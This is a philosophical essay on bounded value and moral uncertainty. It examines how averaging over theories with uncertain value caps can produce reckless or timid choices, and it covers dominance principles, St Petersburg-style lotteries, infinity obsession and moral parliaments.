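Greaves and colleagues also show that people who each avoid risk in the difference they personally make can do worse together. Suppose two people each value the difference they make only up to a cap of two lives. Each can either save two lives with a loss equivalent to 0.1 of a life, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none with equal chance. The gambles are linked so that exactly one succeeds. Each person values the safe option at 1.9 and the gamble at 1, so both choose the safe option and together achieve 3.8. If both had gambled, they would have saved four lives for certain. Capping the combined difference humanity makes would give these two people the same aim, but two civilisations that each capped their own difference could make the same mistake.

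It also matters whether the cap applies to each decision separately, a problem the online discussion raised with lottery tickets. Suppose someone caps the difference made by each decision at 100 star systems, and a ticket priced at 0.05 star systems gives a one in a thousand chance of winning 100. They value the ticket at 0.1, so they buy it. They would also buy ten such tickets if offered them one at a time, all for the same draw. But they would refuse the ten tickets as a bundle priced at 0.5, because the prize of 1,000 star systems counts as only 100, so the bundle is still worth only 0.1 to them.

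Another way to exclude the past is to count only one's causal future, the part of the universe that one's actions could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better, and that it can lead people with the same values to work against each other. In their example, two average utilitarians choose at different times, and each ignores whatever is already past. The first creates either a person with welfare 0, who will be gone before the second chooses, or a person with welfare −1, who will live later. The second then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6. If the first creates the life at 0, the second will ignore it and create the one at 6, which the first counts as an average of 3. If the first creates the life at −1, the second will create the three at 5, which raises the average to 3.5. So the first creates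 the life at −1, although both would have preferred the life at 0 followed by the three at 5.

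## What an unlimited average means for choice, and how to avoid it

Someone with an infinite expected cap is reckless, even if every theory they take seriously is timid. Many people adopt a cap to avoid recklessness, so such a person may want to know which of their commitments makes them reckless and what the drawbacks of dropping it would be.

### How one reckless theory makes a person reckless

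Beckstead and Thomas's general result rests on three assumptions about gambles with finitely many possible outcomes:

- Each theory in which you have some credence ranks these gambles by expected utility, using its own utility function.
- You also rank them by expected utility, using a utility function of your own.
- If every theory in which you have credence ranks A at least as high as B, you like A at least as much as B. If one of them also ranks A strictly higher, you prefer A.

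Beckstead and Thomas call the last of these the Pareto assumption. It applies only when the preferred option isn't worse according to any of the theories. For example, if a more equal outcome is better according to egalitarianism and equally good according to utilitarianism, someone with credence in both should prefer it. The assumption is most plausible when the probabilities of the outcomes don't depend on which theory is true.

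Harsanyi's theorem was originally about a social planner and the people the planner serves. With theories in place of people, it says that your utility function is a weighted sum of theirs,

u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

where every weight is positive. One unbounded term therefore makes you reckless, unless another theory counts the same prizes as bad and cancels it out.

Relaxing the Pareto assumption a little doesn't help. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, considers someone who may prefer B to A even when every theory ranks A at least as high, as long as their utility for B exceeds their utility for A by at most ε. Their utility function must then be within ε/2 of a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, plus a constant. If their utility function is bounded, that sum must be bounded too, so the reckless theory gets a weight of exactly zero.

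### When the list of theories is infinite

A person with an infinite expected cap has an infinite list of theories, to which this form of the theorem doesn't apply.

Zhou (1997), in *Harsanyi's utilitarianism theorems*, extended the result to groups of any size. The overall utility function still depends linearly on the members' functions, and under some regularity conditions we can write it as an integral. But McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, point out that with infinitely many members, a linear rule need not be a sum. It can depend on the whole pattern of the members' utilities in a way that no list of individual weights captures. They recover an ordinary sum if each gamble involves only finitely many people, but that doesn't help with caps, because every theory about the cap assigns some value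 to every star system below its cap.

Two examples show what can happen with caps of 2, 4, 8 and so on.

Suppose Carla gives all her credence to these capped theories and none to the linear view, but ranks gambles by x + V(x), where V is the average of the capped theories. She satisfies all three assumptions. Any gamble with finitely many outcomes has a largest prize, and every theory with a cap above that prize ranks the gamble just as the linear view does. So if no capped theory ranks A below the alternative, the linear view doesn't either. Carla can therefore give weight to a theory in which she has no credence.

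Dev has some credence in the linear view as well as in the same capped theories. He gives the theory with a cap of 2ⁿ a weight of 4⁻ⁿ and the linear view no weight. His utility function never exceeds 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so he is timid. He also satisfies the Pareto assumption, because whenever the linear view ranks A above B, so do all the theories with high enough caps, and those have positive weight. When the list of theories is infinite, a person can therefore have credence in a reckless theory, satisfy all three assumptions and still be timid.

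So for an infinite list of theories, the three assumptions neither require recklessness nor rule it out, and whether someone is reckless depends on the weights. Someone with an infinite expected cap is reckless because they weight theories by credence and scale them to have equal slopes. Beckstead and Thomas could avoid comparing value across theories, but an argument from infinitely many timid theories requires such a comparison.

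### A lottery with finite value on every theory

In an online discussion of unbounded utilities, one participant believed that utility was bounded, but didn't know the bound and thought the bound's expected value was infinite. They asked whether this would avoid the problems caused by infinite expected values. Another participant replied that a weighted sum of utility functions is itself a utility function, so if the sum is unbounded, all the usual arguments against unbounded utility apply to it.

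We can check this with the doubling example, where the cap is 2ⁿ with credence 2⁻ⁿ and V(2ⁿ) = n + 1. The ordinary St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2ⁿ star systems with probability 2⁻ⁿ, has a finite average value of 3 here, so it is exactly as good as four star systems for certain.

To cause trouble, the prizes must grow much faster. Suppose a lottery pays 2^(2ⁿ) star systems with probability 2⁻ⁿ: a 1/2 chance of 4, a 1/4 chance of 16, a 1/8 chance of 256, a 1/16 chance of 65,536 and so on. The nth prize has a value of 2ⁿ + 1, so it adds

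2⁻ⁿ × (2ⁿ + 1) = 1 + 2⁻ⁿ

to the average. Each prize adds more than 1, and there are infinitely many, so the average is infinite. Yet no theory values the lottery at more than its own cap:

| Cap | Credence | Value of the lottery | Credence × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 1,024 | 1/1,024 | 166 | 0.16 |

The numbers in the last column shrink, but too slowly for their sum to be finite. The theory with a cap of 2ᵏ contributes at least 1/k, so the sum is at least 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

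The averaging person prefers this lottery to every prize it could give. This conflicts with a principle that Beckstead and Thomas call prospect-outcome dominance: if gamble A is better than every possible outcome of gamble B, then A is better than B. If A and B are both this lottery, the principle implies that the lottery is better than itself.

None of the capped theories has this problem on its own; it appears only when we average them. On each theory, nothing, not even the lottery, is better than a prize that reaches the cap, so all but finitely many of the prizes are at least as good as the lottery.

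Refusing to use infinite averages doesn't avoid the conflict. For any prize, we can cut the lottery off after enough terms that the resulting finite gamble has a higher average value than the prize. The full lottery never turns out worse than the shortened one, so it should be at least as good. Beckstead and Thomas call this principle outcome-outcome dominance. They construct a similar gamble for any reckless view, whether or not it uses expected utility, and conclude that such a view must reject one of the two dominance principles.

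Nobody could honour this lottery in our universe, since every prize from the seventh on is larger than 10^22 star systems. If the payouts stop at 10^22 star systems, the lottery's value falls from infinity to about 8.1, so it is as good as getting about 146 star systems for certain.

### Arguments for bounded utility

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, give an example of what such preferences can lead to. Lin values money linearly and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble. A stranger offers her $100 plus a ticket to another such gamble, decided by a different coin, in exchange for hers. The round trip to make the swap costs $50, less than the $100 she would gain, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever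 the other ticket had paid, so she was bound to end up worse off than if she had stayed at home.

In another version, the stranger is coming to tell Lin what her own ticket has paid, and will then offer to swap it for the other ticket for $100. Lin can predict that any finite result will disappoint her and that she will agree to swap. She would rather not end up with an equivalent ticket and $100 less, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting.

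Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if you would prefer A to B whatever the answer to some question, you should prefer A to B now, even if the question has infinitely many possible answers. Savage proposed the same principle for questions with finitely many answers, and it is commonly defended on the grounds that people who violate it make choices that are sure to leave them worse off. Russell and Isaacs argue that this defense supports the infinite version equally well, since even before you look out of a window, you have no finite list of everything you might see.

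Someone could reply that rationality governs single choices, not sequences of them, so Lin does nothing wrong at any point. Russell and Isaacs answer that this reply would undermine the argument for Savage's version just as much.

If we replace Lin's tickets with tickets for the faster-growing lottery and her dollars with small amounts of good, the person who averages will act as she does. Someone who is certain of a particular cap won't, because maximizing a bounded utility function always satisfies the principle. The argument is about a person's overall preferences, so capping every theory is not enough to answer it.

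The same is true of other arguments for bounded utility. In 1999, the philosopher Vann McGee described an infinite series of bets that each look favourable to someone with unbounded utility but together guarantee a loss. One reply is that when infinitely many strategies are available, every strategy may be worse than some other, so we can't blame anyone for choosing a bad one. Russell and Isaacs note that this reply doesn't excuse Lin, because no available strategy is sure to do better than staying at home.

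Savage's full set of axioms covers gambles with infinitely many outcomes and implies that utility is bounded. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, in their usual form, establish expected utility only for gambles with finitely many outcomes, so they allow unbounded utility. Some people would revise Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utility for gambles with infinitely many outcomes too. But all these axioms constrain the utility function a person acts on, which here is V.

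Russell and Isaacs rule out gambles whose value no outcome could have, though they don't object to infinite utilities themselves. The lottery with the fast-growing prizes is one such gamble. It is better than any finite amount of good, but because its prize is sure to be finite, it is worse than anything that is better than every finite amount.

Separately, Baker doubts that anyone can exclude every unbounded theory. Proposing a bounded version of such a theory adds another candidate without ruling out the original. Baker also thinks it seems rationally permissible to value happy days linearly and to be risk-neutral about them. If so, we can't be certain that rational utility must be bounded, and we should keep some credence in the linear view.

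### How large a prize it takes

A person can be reckless in principle and still never take a long shot. The table shows how many star systems a gamble must offer to be as good as one guaranteed star system.

| Credences about the cap | Chance of 1 in 1,000 | Chance of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Linear view | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Even spread, 1 to 10^100 | 1,026 | 1.06 million |
| α = 0.5 | 250,500 | 2.5 × 10^11 |
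| α = 0.9 | 10^20 | 10^50 |
| α = 1 | 10^434 | 10^434,294 |
| α = 1.1 | no prize is enough | no prize is enough |

The entries for α = 1 come from solving 1 + ln x = 1,000 and 1 + ln x = 1,000,000. With 10^22 star systems within reach, a person with α = 1 would refuse both gambles whatever we could offer, as would the timid person with α = 1.1. Someone with the even spread is also timid, but would take a one-in-a-million chance of 1.06 million star systems. A person with α = 0.9 would accept the first gamble for a prize within reach, but not the second.

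This comparison assumes that we know how much good is achievable. Beckstead and Thomas argue that we can't rule out infinite payoffs given current cosmology, and that reckless people must be "infinity-obsessed", meaning that they prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite payoff.

If a theory has cap C, an infinite amount of good is worth C, so averaged across theories it is worth the expected cap. For someone with α = 1.1, the expected cap is 11, so a one-in-a-million chance of infinite good is worth only 0.000011. For someone with α = 1, the expected cap is infinite, so the same chance is worth more than all 10^22 star systems. These two people would make similar choices about any finite future within reach, but a tiny credence in infinite payoffs makes them disagree completely.

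A finite expected cap prevents this obsession in principle, but not always in practice. With the even spread, the expected cap is about 4 × 10^97, so a 1 in 10^97 chance of infinite good would outweigh a guaranteed star system.

Infinity obsession might not change many decisions today. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that helping civilisation survive and flourish may be the best way to pursue both finite and infinite payoffs. But infinity obsession would change our reasons for those decisions in strange ways. The main reason to avoid smoking might be to live long enough for someone to find a way to give us infinite value, and lung cancer might be a minor consideration.

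They also imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite payoffs are impossible. These descendants can build a finite utopia or keep looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If they were infinity-obsessed, they would probably spend nearly all their resources on the search, and would continue as long as they thought an infinite payoff might be possible.

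### Keeping the average bounded

Equal-range scaling always keeps the average bounded, and variance scaling sometimes does, but both make value less sensitive to how high the cap is. A person who wants to keep equal slopes could instead change their credences or transform the average.

Cutting off the tail is dogmatic, and it may not help much if the tail is heavy. With α = 1 and the earlier cutoff at 10^100, infinite good is worth 231 star systems, so a person would give up a sure star system only for at least a 0.4% chance of it. With the cutoff at 10^1000, it would be worth about 2,300. But with α = 0.5, it is worth 2 × 10^50 with the lower cutoff and 2 × 10^500 with the higher one. The average is bounded in each case, but a person with α = 0.5 would still give up a sure star system for an extremely small chance of infinite good.

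If we ignore every theory with a credence below one in a million, the result depends on how we divide up the theories, even though this rule may sound less arbitrary. In the doubling example, it would exclude all caps above 2^19. If credence is instead spread smoothly over possible caps, every exact cap has a credence of zero, and the rule would exclude them all.

Another option is to keep the credences but average a bounded function of the value V instead of V itself. For example, one could rank gambles by the average of 100V/(100 + V), which increases with V but never exceeds 100.

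The drawback is that the person will sometimes reject an option that is better on every theory. Suppose every possible cap is at least 2, and the choice is between one star system for certain and a 50.2% chance of two. On every theory, the gamble is worth 1.004 and the sure star system is worth 1. But the transformed value is 0.984 for the gamble and 0.990 for the sure star system, so the person refuses the gamble. Replacing 100 with a million would make such cases rarer but wouldn't eliminate them.

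None of the theories implies that we should use 100, either. If the person is unsure which number to use and averages over the possibilities, they are again averaging bounded functions with an unknown limit. If V is unbounded and the expected limit is infinite, the new average is unbounded too.

### Rules that don't average

Under My Favourite Theory, which the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend, you follow the theory in which you have the most credence. In the doubling example, this is the theory with a cap of 2, which has half of your credence. You would then be indifferent between two star systems and a million. Yet the million is at least as good according to every theory, and better according to the theories that share the other half of your credence. Your indifference would violate the Pareto assumption without avoiding any risk.

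The rule also works badly when many theories are similar, as with the 98 versions of prioritarianism. If credence is spread smoothly over caps, no theory is the favourite.

A moral parliament gives each theory delegates in proportion to its credence and lets them negotiate and vote. Suppose they vote without negotiating on whether to give up a sure star system for a chance p of the best feasible future. If p is more than one in 10^22, delegates whose theory has a cap above 1/p will support the gamble, so the median cap decides the vote. With α = 1, the median is 2, so the gamble needs more than a 50% chance of success, compared with 2% under averaging. With α = 0.5, the median is 4, so the gamble needs more than a 25% chance, compared with five in a trillion under averaging.

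This avoids recklessness whatever the credences are. If every theory has a cap, there is always some number high enough that theories with more than half of the credence have caps below it. If the chance of winning is small enough, those theories all imply that we shouldn't gamble a sure star system, however large the prize.

But majority votes can go round in circles. Suppose credence is split equally between caps of 10, 100 and 1,000, and the delegates choose among three gambles:

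| Gamble | Cap 10 | Cap 100 | Cap 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 80% chance of 10 star systems, 10% chance of 1,000 | 9 | 18 | 108 |
| B: 50% chance of 100 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| D: 20% chance of 1,000 | 2 | 20 | 200 |

In a majority vote, A beats B by two to one, B beats D, and D beats A. Someone who starts with B and follows the majority would pay a little to swap it for A, a little more to swap A for D, and a little more to get B back. Beckstead and Thomas show that any way of ranking gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive, and simple majority voting is non-transitive. Averaging avoids this cycle, scoring D at 74, A at 45 and B at 35.

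Delegates who could bargain might avoid some cycles, but the outcome would then depend on the bargaining rules. In the online exchange, the participant who suggested a moral parliament suspected that such alternatives to averaging could all be exploited in this way.

One could also deny that any interesting norms govern how to act when you are unsure which theory is right. Beckstead and Thomas note that normative externalists, such as the philosopher Brian Weatherson, might say this. This view removes the pressure to be reckless, but it doesn't help someone who is unsure about the cap and has to choose.

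### Accepting recklessness

The remaining option is to keep V as it is. Beckstead and Thomas concede that our intuitions against recklessness may be unreliable, because we find enormous payoffs hard to comprehend. In real life, we would also suspect that an offer of a tiny chance of a vast prize was a trick, or that our evidence was mistaken. If we could be sure the probabilities were correct, gambling might be reasonable. The conflict with the dominance principles is harder to explain away, since it doesn't depend on intuitions about large numbers.

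Perhaps nobody will ever face a gamble with an infinite average value. McCutcheon (2021), in *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations*, argues for something close to this. If you give some credence to a single upper bound on the expected utility of all possible gambles, and accept that only a limited amount of utility can accrue in a fixed time, then principles for reasoning from your own existence as an observer put finite limits on the expected value of gambles advertised as having none. This holds even if you think there is some chance that all gambles advertised as having infinite value are genuine.

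If a person's V is unbounded, the single upper bound would have to come from the physical world, as a limit on how much good anyone could ever produce. McCutcheon's argument could then make an offer of the fast-growing lottery less worrying. But V would still be unbounded, and the person would still have to say what they would do if the lottery were certain to be genuine.

Accepting recklessness also weakens a main reason for being certain that value has a cap. Someone who gave the linear view no credence because it allows gambles like St Petersburg now accepts similar gambles under V. Unless they have another reason to reject the linear view, they should give it some credence. With α = 1, even at a credence of one in a million, the linear view would supply almost all of the value of 10^22 star systems, and they would take chances far smaller than the 2% they required before.
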